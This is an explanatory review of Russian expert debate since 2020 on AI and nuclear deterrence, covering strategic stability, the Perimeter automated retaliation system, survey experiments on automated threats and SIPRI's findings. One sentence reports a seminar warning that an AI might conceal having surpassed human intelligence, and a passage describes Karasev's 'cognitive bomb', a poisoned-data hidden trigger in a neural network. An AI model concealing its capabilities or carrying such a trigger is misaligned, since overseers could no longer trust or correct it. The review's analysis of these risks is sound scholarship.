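# Russian experts on artificial intelligence and nuclear deterrence since 2020

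## Strategic stability in Russian usage and the people who write about it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Since 2020 Russian academics, serving and retired officers and think-tank analysts have debated how artificial intelligence (AI) affects that threat. AI can sort radar signals, plan strikes, guide missiles in flight and search satellite images for hidden launchers. Some of these uses would make retaliation more certain and others could help an opponent prevent it, so few of the Russian writers give a simple answer. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, thinks such technologies cannot be classed as strictly stabilising or destabilising, because much depends on the scenario in which they are used and on how the other side responds.

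### Striking first and striking back

A threat of retaliation deters only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. *What Factors Affect Strategic Stability?* (Savelyev and Alexandria, 2022) recounts how the Soviet and American arsenals reached a point at which each side could inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a strike on its own forces, and nuclear war between them lost any purpose. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to prevent such retaliation by destroying the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. It need not destroy all of them if the attacker's defences can stop the weapons that survive. In a joint statement of May 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *JOINT STATEMENT by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the two governments described a plan of this kind that they attribute to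 their rivals. The attacker strikes first with precise conventional weapons, or with a mix of nuclear and conventional ones, and then relies on air and missile defence to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is why Russian texts pay attention to missile defence, even though it destroys nothing on the ground by itself.

A state that fears such an attack can plan to retaliate after impact, once it has established what happened, with whatever missiles it has left. This allows time for checking, but it depends on launchers surviving and orders still reaching them. The alternative is launch on warning, which Russian texts call a retaliatory-meeting strike. The early-warning system (the satellites, radars and command posts that detect a missile attack, SPRN in Russian) reports incoming missiles, and the leadership launches its own before they land. The attraction, as Alexander Nikitin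 explains in a passage on China's new silos in *Strategic Review 2025*, is that an attacker cannot destroy missiles that have already left the ground. The drawback is that the leadership has little time to decide. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, detection and confirmation use up part of that, and a false alarm that nobody catches could start a war.

AI could affect launch on warning mainly by making detection faster and more reliable. It could affect retaliation after impact by helping an enemy find mobile launchers and submarines, or by helping the attacked state keep transmitting orders through a damaged network. That network and the people and procedures around it make up nuclear command and control.

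### The narrow and the broad meaning

Strategic stability began as a narrow military idea. Russian authors still cite the June 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (American Presidency Project) as the source of its definition. The statement lists aims but does not formally define the term. The two sides would seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. Specialists later turned the aim about incentives into the definition of strategic stability as a balance of nuclear forces in which neither side has an incentive to strike first.

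The governments did not specify what would count as an incentive. According to Savelyev and Alexandria, most experts took it to mean the ability to deliver a disarming strike. Stefanovich, in the PIR Center's *CHAPTER 2. NUCLEAR WEAPONS*, derives the incentive from an adversary's offensive actions that would degrade one's arsenal, from defences that could defeat one's retaliation, or from both. On this reading, only offensive strategic weapons, missile defence, air defence and anti-submarine capabilities matter. Treaties regulated the numbers of weapons. Fyodor Voitolovsky, in an article on the IMEMO website (2025), writes that parity meant the two powers did not have to stay ahead of each other, since each retained enough weapons for a retaliatory strike that would cause unacceptable damage.

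The broad usage has presidential backing. On 25 June 2016 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping signed a statement, circulated in Russian as the United Nations' *Письмо представителей Китая и Российской Федерации при Организации Объединенных Наций* (2016), in which they objected to treating strategic stability as a purely military concept from the nuclear field. They described it as a condition of international relations with a political and a military side. Politically, it requires respect for international law, for the UN Charter's rules on force and for the legitimate interests of all states, without interference in their politics. Militarily, it requires states to keep their forces at the minimum that national security demands, refrain from arms programmes and alliances that others would see as a threat and feel compelled to answer, and settle disputes through dialogue. The May 2025 statement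 applies the term in this broad sense to the expansion of alliances, missile deployments near borders, the American Golden Dome missile-defence project and the stationing of nuclear weapons with allies. It includes only one paragraph on military AI, about the need for further cooperation.

Specialists elsewhere also stretch the term "strategic stability", but Russians seem to stretch it furthest. When Berls, Ratz and Rose (2018) questioned American, European and Russian specialists for *Rising Nuclear Dangers*, the Russians took the broadest view, including economic relations, NATO's expansion and the growing independence of former Soviet republics. The survey was informal, so it is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is. Savelyev and Alexandria, whose own article reports a survey of twenty Russian experts, complain that strategic stability has become almost a synonym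 for security. They prefer to call the broad version "the sustainability of political-military relations", and they point out that negotiators on both sides still use the narrow one when they assess nuclear treaties. There is still a case for a broader view because, as Stefanovich observes, a concept built around preventing a first strike does nothing to prevent fighting below that threshold, where new technologies offer more and more possibilities.

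An expert's conclusion about AI can depend on which meaning of strategic stability the expert uses. Vadim Kozyulin, in his April 2026 slides *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"), divides strategic stability into two concepts. Crisis stability holds when neither side has serious means or motives for a first strike, even in a crisis. Arms-race stability depends on whether states have incentives to expand their strategic arsenals sharply. Kozyulin concludes that military AI can undermine arms-race stability, and much of his evidence is about US military spending. By his figures, the US military budget grew by 26.4% between 2010 and 2024, from $691.2 billion to $873.5 billion, while research and development spending grew by 129.1%, from $63.3 billion to $145 billion.

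Someone who holds to the narrow meaning could accept every one of these figures and still withhold judgment, because a research budget does not show that anybody can destroy Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike. By the standard of the 2016 statement the same figures count against stability straight away, provided that other states see a threat in them and feel they must respond. (The sums also cover all military research, including hypersonic weapons and space systems, so they say little about AI's own share in the race.)

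### What Russian authors call AI

Stefanovich divides military AI roughly into decision-support systems and onboard systems. A decision-support system sorts data and proposes assessments or options to a commander. It might estimate the scale of an attack from radar tracks, or suggest which missiles to assign to which targets. An onboard system sits inside a missile, drone or interceptor and guides it after launch. Stefanovich adds that the categories can overlap, especially in drone swarms.

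The distinction matters most for human control, the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. An onboard system in a nuclear missile starts working after someone has given the order to fire, while decision support comes before the order and may influence it, even if the officer can reject the advice. The related terms "automated" and "automatic" regularly cause trouble in translation. In Russian usage, an automated system speeds up work that still needs human action, while an automatic one acts without it. A fully automated command system in this sense may still be unable to launch anything by itself.

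The age of the technology also matters. An expert system, the older kind of AI, applies rules that specialists wrote in advance, such as raising the alarm when the sensor and the radar give certain readings. In machine learning, the program derives its own patterns from large numbers of examples. Expert systems are easier to inspect but cannot handle cases the specialists did not foresee. Learning systems can cope with more variety, but their errors are harder to predict, especially where real examples are scarce, as they are for nuclear attacks.

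Official Russian definitions of AI do not require a system to learn. The Defence Ministry's encyclopedia, as Romashkina and Stefanovich quote it in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Affairs*, defines AI as research into devices that simulate and replace human intellectual activity, together with the practical results of that research. The Strategic Missile Forces (RVSN), the branch of the military that operates Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, used a very similar definition in their own 2009 encyclopedia. According to *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a set of Knowt study notes on later research, the branch then counted decision support, smart weapons with onboard control, and expert systems as AI. In their chapter published in 2026, Romashkina and Stefanovich write that the missile forces are using advances in AI to create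 decision-support systems and smart weapons, in particular onboard control systems. This may describe new work with neural networks, but it nearly repeats the 2009 list and does not by itself establish that such work exists.

Some military authors have tried to define AI more strictly. Major General Vasily Burenok, whose 2021 article Fink (2021) reviews in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, objected to the fashion for calling almost any programmed control system AI. In his view, a system is AI only if it can learn, adapt, and make decisions with incomplete information in situations for which nobody has written an algorithm. Much of what Russian publications describe as military AI would not meet that definition.

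### The institutions and their authors

IMEMO, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations, produces much of the civilian writing. It belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and also receives state research grants; the Russian Science Foundation supported Stefanovich's 2025 article. Stefanovich is a research fellow at IMEMO's Center for International Security. Natalia Romashkina heads a group on information security there, according to IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the Stimson Center Report*.

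MGIMO University, which trains diplomats, and the Diplomatic Academy both answer to the Foreign Ministry. Nikitin works at MGIMO. Kozyulin is chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy, which he now lists as part of MGIMO. The Russian government is the founder of the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university. Two of its best-known experts on nuclear matters, Sergei Karaganov and Vasily Kashin, became known for work on subjects other than AI. Karaganov has argued for a lower threshold for nuclear use, and Kashin is a specialist on China's armed forces whom both Nikitin and Stefanovich cite.

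The PIR Center, a non-governmental organisation that works on nuclear non-proliferation, has close ties to MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. The two run a joint master's programme (PIR Center, *Students of MA Program International Security Named Winners of the Diplomatic Module*, 2026). At a seminar they held on AI and international security in December 2025, Yulia Tseshkovskaya of the PIR Center's advisory board warned that an AI system might conceal having surpassed human intelligence (PIR Center, 2025). The president ordered the creation of the Russian International Affairs Council in 2010, with the Foreign Ministry and the Academy of Sciences among its founders. The council mostly publishes people who work elsewhere. Stefanovich and Alexander Yermakov wrote for it on non-nuclear deterrence in 2020, and its website carries a Russian-Chinese report on AI by Bazlutskaya, Hao and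 colleagues, with a chapter by Marina Krynzhina of MGIMO.

This civilian community is small. *Strategic Review 2025* by Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026) has eleven authors, ten at IMEMO and one at MGIMO, whose press published the book. Stefanovich has written for IMEMO, the PIR Center and the Council, and the PIR Center hosts Kozyulin's slides. When several of these institutions appear to agree, they may be publishing the same few people.

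The Defence Ministry funds and supervises the military side. Its 46th Central Research Institute studies how Russia should develop and buy future weapons, and since 2021 has been the lead organisation for research on military AI, according to the Knowt notes. Burenok is its most prominent author. Fink describes him as a former head who keeps close ties with the institute. He also presides over the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky is the main author at the General Staff academy, which he heads and which trains senior commanders. He wrote in 2021 that Russia should introduce self-learning AI in fields from intelligence to strategic forecasting and decision-making. Both men published in *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), the ministry's journal of military theory.

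Researchers at the Peter the Great Military Academy, the missile forces' own school, proposed a mathematical model in 2015 for automating the supply of mobile missile units. According to the Knowt notes, Matvienko and Uvarov sorted the missile forces' possible uses of AI into eight classes in 2021, and Igor Fazletdinov insists on keeping people in the control loop of nuclear systems.

Russian officers and civilians who write about AI and nuclear weapons belong to two expert communities that "only occasionally overlap", according to Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023). Officers concentrate on military and technical problems, while civilians look at the same problems through diplomacy and politics. Shakirov is a researcher who worked at the PIR Center and the Diplomatic Academy before moving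 to Johns Hopkins University (European Leadership Network, *Oleg Shakirov*). He drew on military journals for early warning, command and support functions, and on international-relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. He also found that Russians have no common vocabulary for AI, even among themselves.

Shakirov's finding is a bibliographer's judgment, not a count of citations, and it has exceptions. Romashkina and Stefanovich, for example, cite an article from *Military Thought* and an interview with the commander of the missile forces. Still, the split matters in practice because the civilians who judge whether AI is stabilising mostly do not build or operate the systems, while the officers who know the systems write about efficiency and rarely ask how Washington would view an improvement.

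### What open sources cannot show

Romashkina and Stefanovich call AI in the nuclear and missile field "the most sensitive issue", and their own chapter reflects that sensitivity. They name American contractors, contracts and programmes, but list the purposes of AI in Russia's nuclear forces only in general terms and give no performance data. Fink noticed the same imbalance in Burenok, who discussed American programmes but avoided comparing them with Russian ones. The Defence Ministry approved a concept for AI weapons in 2022 but has not published it.

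The open literature is decent evidence of what Russian specialists think they can usefully say in public. It does not show whether any Russian warning or command system, including the back-up system Perimeter, relies on machine learning, how often such software makes mistakes in tests, or how much time an officer would have to question its output. Outsiders also cannot tell whether classified studies reach the same conclusions as published ones.

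The war in Ukraine narrowed the field further. Since March 2022 Russian law has allowed prison sentences for spreading what the authorities deem false information about the armed forces, and nearly all the authors named here work for the state or for institutions close to it. An article that praises a Russian system, or finds no fault with it, is therefore weak evidence that the system works. Criticising American programmes carries no such risk and is much more common. Earlier texts also need care, because they predate the invasion. When Savelyev and Alexandria finished theirs, nearly all the experts they had questioned still expected to deal with threats to stability by negotiating with the West.

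## Automated retaliation and the Russian debate on AI before 2020

Russia had a system for retaliating with little or no human help long before anyone there debated military AI. The Soviet government began work on Perimeter in 1974, and the system entered service in 1985. Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains why it was built in *Autonomy in Russian Nuclear Forces* (2019). The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each superpower defend only one region against missiles. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and for the rest of the country it had to rely on the threat of retaliation. To keep that threat credible, Perimeter was meant to get a launch order to the surviving missiles even if an American strike killed the leaders or cut their communications.

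### Who gives the order in Perimeter

Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served in the missile forces and the General Staff. In his description, as summarised in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action*, officials switch the system on during a crisis, and seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then monitor for a nuclear explosion. If they detect one, the system tries to contact the political and military leadership. If it cannot, authority to launch passes to officers in an underground bunker.

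Yarynich also spoke to the magazine *Wired*. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, noted that the decision could fall to whoever was on duty, who might be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old fresh from the military academy. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes how command missiles carry the order once it is given. They climb thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which could then launch even if their crews were dead.

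Topychkanov describes a different sequence, in which Perimeter can also go on alert by itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack. It sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff, which consults the president if he is alive and reachable. If no answer comes, the request goes to the president's nuclear briefcase, and then to any missile forces command centre. The system starts the retaliation only if none of them answers. Authorised commanders can see each change of status and cancel it at any stage. Topychkanov therefore holds that the design keeps a human in the loop, although he accepts that it can also run without one.

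Yarynich and Topychkanov describe different kinds of human control. In Yarynich's account, nothing launches until an officer acts, whereas in Topychkanov's the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Human control in the second case amounts to a veto, which works only while someone with the authority to use it is alive and connected, and Perimeter exists for situations in which no such person is left.

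Blair (1993) went further in the *New York Times*, describing a system that would launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He cited an exercise on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Observing the two launches from outside does not show whether an officer or a machine would have given the order in a war.

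Specialists disagree on how much of the system ever worked. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a 2001 book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, the Soviet Union never activated the full design and operated only the command missiles. Yarynich maintained in 2009 that the whole system worked and that Russia was still upgrading it. Russia froze Perimeter in 1995, when it took part of its nuclear forces off alert. In 2011 the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that it was operational again, and no official has explained why. In all these accounts, the system follows a chain of fixed conditions and does not require machine learning.

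### The case for automation and the case against

The argument for such a system is that it deters a first strike on a country's leaders. An attacker would launch that strike hoping to leave nobody able to order retaliation, so the strike is pointless if retaliation comes anyway. The system can deter only an opponent who knows about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. *Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons* (Sharikov, 2018) quotes Yarynich telling an American reporter that this secrecy was "utter stupidity".

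A system like Perimeter can have another benefit that does not depend on publicity. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's informants, said the Soviets built Perimeter partly to restrain themselves. A leader who receives an uncertain warning of attack is under pressure to launch before the missiles land. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is true.

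The false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows why waiting matters. Shortly after midnight, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, could not establish whether the alarm was real, but he trusted his instinct and correctly reported it to his superiors as false. Perimeter was not yet in service, but it would have given Soviet leaders one more reason to tolerate his doubts.

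The same night also provides the best-known argument against automation. A machine connected to those satellites and able to launch would have had no instinct to rely on. Perimeter's designers reduced this danger by requiring signs of explosions as well as a loss of contact, and Topychkanov finds it hard to imagine an alert without a nuclear attack. But these conditions offer less protection in wartime. Conventional bombing or jamming could cut the leadership's communications, and then a single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident or a limited strike, might be enough to set off the sequence. Only the officers in the bunker could then prevent a launch, if the system does leave the decision to them.

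An intruder could also feed an automated retaliation system false evidence of an attack, or disable it so that it didn't respond to a real one. Protecting against one failure tends to make the other more likely. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes this as the "always-never" dilemma, because nuclear weapons should always work when their owner wants them to and never otherwise. Automatic triggers make weapons more likely to go off by mistake, while having many safeguards makes them easier to destroy or disable in a crisis.

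Speed makes errors harder to correct. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city struck by a nuclear weapon would not. They add that machine learning could make errors that are less likely in a rule-based system such as Perimeter.

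One Russian objection to automated retaliation concerns the survival of weapons rather than the risk of error. Colonel General Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in November 2018 that Perimeter worked and that Russia had improved it. But he expected it to become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and deployed such missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. He thought Russia would then have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strike. The treaty collapsed in August 2019.

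Topychkanov supports Esin with figures. The Soviet Union had 39,197 nuclear warheads when Perimeter entered service, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, with 1,420 of them deployed. He concludes that the warheads left after an American attack would be too few for mass retaliation. But deterrence requires only unacceptable damage, which takes far fewer warheads than mass retaliation on the Soviet scale, and a small fraction of the 1,420 could inflict it. Esin is surely right that an automatic launch order is useless if the missiles have been destroyed, but his argument holds only if a first strike and missile defence together could stop nearly all of the warheads.

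### Testing whether automated threats are more credible

Advocates of automation assume that an opponent will find a machine's threat easier to believe than a leader's. A leader may back down rather than commit national suicide, whereas a computer has no stake in surviving. The American political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain.

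Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version he keeps the decision to launch. In the other he announces that AI will launch automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

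| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Significantly lower with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Significantly higher with automation | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

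In the 2023 sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Between 42% and 47% still supported military action. Automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. The 2024 version was a harder test because it dropped the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Each MP read both versions in random order because the sample was too small to divide.

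The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think it any likelier to end in nuclear use, which does not fit the theory well. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a later article for general readers, introduces the result by saying that automated threats were more credible, which is true of the citizens but not of the MPs.

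The experiment is only indirect evidence about Perimeter. In its scenario, Russia uses automation to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter is meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia itself, a threat that is already fairly believable. Intelligence agencies in the scenario also confirm the automation, which removes a doubt that real governments would have, since a state cannot easily prove that its machine has no hidden override. The results give some reason to think that a government could gain from automating its threats, but they cannot show that it would accept the risk, or that an opponent actually at war would react as survey respondents do.

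### Russian arguments in 2018 and 2019

Pavel Sharikov, of the Institute for US and Canada Studies in Moscow, thought it unlikely that any great power still had a doomsday device, and he wrote of Dead Hand in the past tense, despite Karakayev's 2011 statement. He was worried about hackers using AI. Self-learning software could look for weaknesses in an opponent's networks and exploit them with little human direction. The most dangerous target would be nuclear command and control, because false signals might be enough to make Russia or the United States launch, even if the attacker controlled no missiles. Sharikov argued that neither country has any interest in provoking a launch, but that a third country or a terrorist group might.

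He conceded there was no evidence that nuclear military facilities were vulnerable to such attacks. The scenario is most serious for a state that relies on launch on warning. In *Новое понимание и пути укрепления многосторонней стратегической стабильности* ("A New Understanding of Multilateral Strategic Stability and Ways to Strengthen It", 2019), Sergei Karaganov and his colleague Dmitry Suslov also warned that cyberattacks on satellites or the early-warning system, including attacks staged by a third party, could lead to war.

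Sharikov doubted that threats could deter cyberattacks. A state has to demonstrate a weapon to make others fear it, but once it demonstrates a cyberweapon, the opponent can repair the weakness it exploits, making the weapon worthless. He proposed an agreement modelled on the ABM Treaty, in which both sides accepted remaining vulnerable. In a shorter version of his argument, the EastWest Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*, he also called for a joint declaration that neither side intends to attack the other's nuclear command systems with cyber or AI tools. The ABM Treaty is a poor model for verification because satellites can photograph an interceptor base but not software, and Sharikov himself thought verification nearly impossible.

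Vadim Kozyulin, then at the PIR Center, was more concerned with how AI would affect a state's own decisions. In a 2018 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he predicted that commanders short of time would hand more and more analysis to machines, until people had "just one button to press" to approve the result. In this scenario, most of the decision-making is already automated while the leaders are alive and in office, whereas Perimeter takes over after they have lost contact.

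He also argued that new technology was blurring the line between nuclear and non-nuclear missions. Precise, low-yield nuclear weapons such as the American B61-12 bomb could be used for battlefield tasks, while hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks could be used for tasks that once required nuclear weapons, such as disabling an enemy's missiles before launch. A state under conventional attack might be unable to tell whether a disarming strike had begun, and might use nuclear weapons sooner. Many of Kozyulin's examples, including the B61-12 and the X-37B spaceplane, are not AI systems, and he does not show how much AI would add to them. He was more exact a year later in his chapter for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Saalman (2019), where he wrote that military AI can undermine stability as long as it increases the capacity for a first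 strike and offers a way to avoid retaliation.

Karaganov and Suslov saw the same blurring but reached a different conclusion about Russia's safety. Their report followed a discussion at the Foreign Ministry in May 2019, where participants disagreed on many points. They wrote that long-range precision weapons, missile defence, anti-satellite weapons and cyberweapons were acquiring strategic effects, which made escalation by mistake more likely and the strategic balance almost impossible to calculate. But they argued that Russia's newest weapons would guarantee unacceptable damage in retaliation for the next 10 to 15 years, whatever the United States built. They therefore considered deliberate nuclear war unlikely and an unintended clash the main danger. They wanted to redefine strategic stability as the ability of nuclear powers to avoid any military clash with one another. Their summary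 mentions AI only briefly, as one of several fields that need rules of conduct.

Karaganov and Suslov's confidence is hard to reconcile with Esin's warning of the year before. If they were right, Russia had little reason to accept the risks of an automatic launch. It had more reason to worry about orders arriving too late if Esin was right, though his own solution was to strike first.

Dmitry Stefanovich was the most favourable to AI. In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he argued that it would help nuclear forces survive, hit their targets and get through missile defences. Software could plan launcher movements to avoid enemy strikes, recognise targets in images and assign warheads to them. Missiles could carry "smart" decoys and change course at random. He expected these improvements to strengthen strategic stability in the Foreign Ministry's sense of the ability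 to strike the enemy and guarantee retaliation. He could cite only modest published Russian work, such as a neural network built to predict how long missile components would last, which had been tested on air-conditioning equipment.

This argument is weakest on accuracy. Launchers that survive and warheads that get through make retaliation more certain, but more accurate warheads are also better at destroying the other side's silos in a first strike. Stefanovich acknowledged that opponents would see new capabilities as a threat and copy them, and he recommended regular talks on nuclear forces and doctrines.

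He was cautious about Perimeter, writing that a human always remains part of the chain and treating a machine that issued and carried out launch orders by itself as a theoretical possibility. He was more troubled by officers who might base their judgment entirely on a machine's conclusions. But he considered full automation technically feasible, and wrote that giving machines advance authority to launch "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly. Michael Horowitz had given a general reason to expect this in the same SIPRI volume as Topychkanov, arguing that states are more likely to automate their retaliatory forces the more vulnerable they believe those forces to be. Whether Russia keeps a person in the chain may therefore depend partly on how safe it thinks its missiles are.

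## Where academics ranked AI among threats to stability, 2020–2021

By 2020 the nuclear powers had acknowledged digital threats to their forces, but only in general terms. The United States cited growing dangers in space and cyberspace in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, and Russia had called the use of information technology as a weapon a threat to strategic stability. Karasev (2020) pointed out in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* that neither government made clear whether it also meant AI or autonomous weapons.

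Pavel Karasev, a senior researcher at IMEMO, wanted to fill this gap while keeping the narrow meaning of strategic stability. He thought the 1990 idea of removing incentives for a first strike was still sound, and he argued that digital technology now affected those incentives and therefore belonged in the concept. He treated AI as part of that technology, along with computer networks and malicious software.

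### How digital technology could upset the balance

Karasev thought the effect of AI depends on how a country plans to use its missiles. Russia is prepared to launch on warning, so better analysis of sensor data should make a mistaken launch less likely, and a faster expert system would give the leadership a little more time. But better information also helps an attacker. If autonomous sea drones could find missile submarines, which have been the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy, the other side would have a new reason to strike first. Karasev also thought that an accurate hypersonic missile with AI on board might undermine stability, because the country under attack might respond with nuclear weapons.

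Karasev wrote in most detail about command systems. A neural network learns from data, so an enemy who tampers with the data could plant what he calls a "cognitive bomb", a hidden flaw that makes the network react in a set way to a particular pattern. An enemy who understands a finished system can also feed it misleading inputs. In experiments, tiny alterations to a picture had completely changed how image-recognition software classified it. Karasev proposed a separate term, "cognitive attack weapons", for tools that exploit the way a mind or a program processes information, because ordinary computer security does not stop them.

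A third method is to break into the network and change what the operator sees. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human to catch the machine's mistakes, because the human would be judging from false data.

Military command networks have some protection against cyberattacks because they are usually custom-built, cut off from the internet and so old that few hackers know the equipment. Karasev believed these advantages were disappearing. The Russian missile forces planned to complete their switch to digital communications by 2020, and British missile submarines ran a modified version of Windows XP. Isolation had not protected Iran's nuclear facilities, where somebody probably brought in malware on a removable drive.

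It is also hard to find out who is responsible for a cyberattack. It can come from anywhere and be made to look like someone else's, and a state that launches on warning has no time to trace it. Karasev concluded that a small country, or even a non-state group, could become "a great cyber power" and so affect a balance it had never agreed to respect. But he also cited an estimate by experts at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, that Stuxnet, the malware used in Iran, cost about $100 million to develop, which few non-state groups could afford.

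Karasev used an American classification of autonomous weapons. Some select and attack targets on their own once activated, others do so while a person watches and can stop them, and the least autonomous attack only targets that a person has selected. He included nuclear command systems among the "intelligent combat systems" to which these degrees of autonomy apply. He expected more autonomy to remove some human errors but add others in the way a system receives and interprets data. Governments had discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on rules. Several leading states, including Russia and the United States, had refused to negotiate a binding ban, which Karasev called a significant step backward.

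Karasev concluded that AI had an "equally great potential" to strengthen or weaken strategic stability. The word "equally" is hard to defend, because he also wrote that nobody had experience of using the new technologies in nuclear command and that any assessment could only be hypothetical. He therefore had no means of comparing the two effects.

Stefanovich (2021), in *30+ лет стратегической стабильности* ("More Than 30 Years of Strategic Stability"), was less alarmed about the same systems. He agreed that attacks on early warning and nuclear command would be the most dangerous attacks in space or cyberspace, because the victim would see even the ability to carry them out as preparation for a disarming strike. But he supposed that the command systems were as robust as any the military had, including against cyberattack. He added that the Soviet Union and Russia had built and trained their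 nuclear forces to fight without satellites. Karasev had pointed out that secrecy makes the real level of protection almost impossible to judge, which is as much a reason to doubt Stefanovich's confidence as Karasev's own fears.

Stefanovich divided the elements of strategic stability into old and new. The old ones were nuclear forces, missile defence, early warning, doctrine and arms control treaties. The new ones were political relations between the great powers, non-nuclear weapons that can perform strategic missions, new technologies (especially in information and communications), space infrastructure, and the condition of nuclear command systems. He set aside the development of automated command to concentrate on missiles and bombers, and did not discuss AI separately.

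His main concern was accurate long-range conventional weapons. He thought they could destroy radars and air defences, but not every strategic target, as some Russian officials had claimed. He doubted that Washington was planning a disarming strike on Russia backed by missile defence, but no treaty limited the weapons involved, so Russian planners had to prepare for the worst case. He judged the situation "far from catastrophic", since Russia and the United States could still retaliate under any conditions.

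### How much AI the nuclear forces had

Neither man had much evidence about systems already in service. The fullest attempt to collect it was SIPRI's June 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed open sources on eight nuclear-armed states. Petr Topychkanov was one of its five authors.

For Russia, they listed several systems in use, including Perimeter, the onboard guidance of hypersonic cruise missiles, and Kasatka, electronic equipment for aircraft and drones that automatically detects submarines and other targets. Another was Nerekhta, a guard robot able to select and fire at targets by itself, which had protected Topol-M missiles in an exercise near Irkutsk in 2016. Two nuclear-powered weapons were still in development: the Poseidon underwater drone and the Burevestnik cruise missile, which is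 supposed to change course to avoid missile defences.

This list uses a broad definition of AI, since it includes Perimeter, which follows fixed rules. Russian developers had only recently begun to explore machine learning, and the armed forces expected it to help mainly with recognising objects in satellite images and analysing data from early-warning radars and satellites. Boulanin and colleagues inferred that machine learning "remains detached from strategic command and control and from nuclear force delivery".

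That was a reasonable reading of the public record in 2020, but the word "detached" is too reassuring for a country that may launch on warning. Its leaders would act on the analysis of radar and satellite data, so a learning system used in that analysis could influence a nuclear decision without being connected to the equipment that transmits the order.

When the air force unveiled a modernised Tu-22M3M bomber in 2018, the commander of long-range aviation said the plane "has artificial intelligence". Boulanin and colleagues could not establish whether the plane actually had AI or what the AI did.

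They also doubted that Russia could keep up. The head of Sberbank, which helped draft the national AI strategy, estimated that the country had 6,000 to 6,500 AI researchers in 2017, while Amazon alone employed more than 10,000 people on its Alexa voice assistant. Russia depended on foreign chips, and corruption and state interference had driven investors away from its best-known technology park. The national strategy of October 2019 covered only civilian uses, and Russia had no public strategy for military AI.

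According to SIPRI, being behind in AI matters for deterrence in two ways. If the stronger power uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, the weaker one may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, whereas AI in the weaker power's forces could restore the balance. A state may also react to a rival's investment long before any weapon is ready, even if the investment has nothing to do with nuclear forces. Still, Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone causing a nuclear war, and thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

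### The survey of December 2021

At the end of 2021 Savelyev and Alexandria asked twenty Russian specialists which factors affected strategic stability or would affect it by 2036. They chose the specialists for their experience and standing, regardless of political views. Four others on the original list could not take part. Eighteen of the twenty had higher research degrees, at least a third had practical experience of arms control negotiations, and four were generals.

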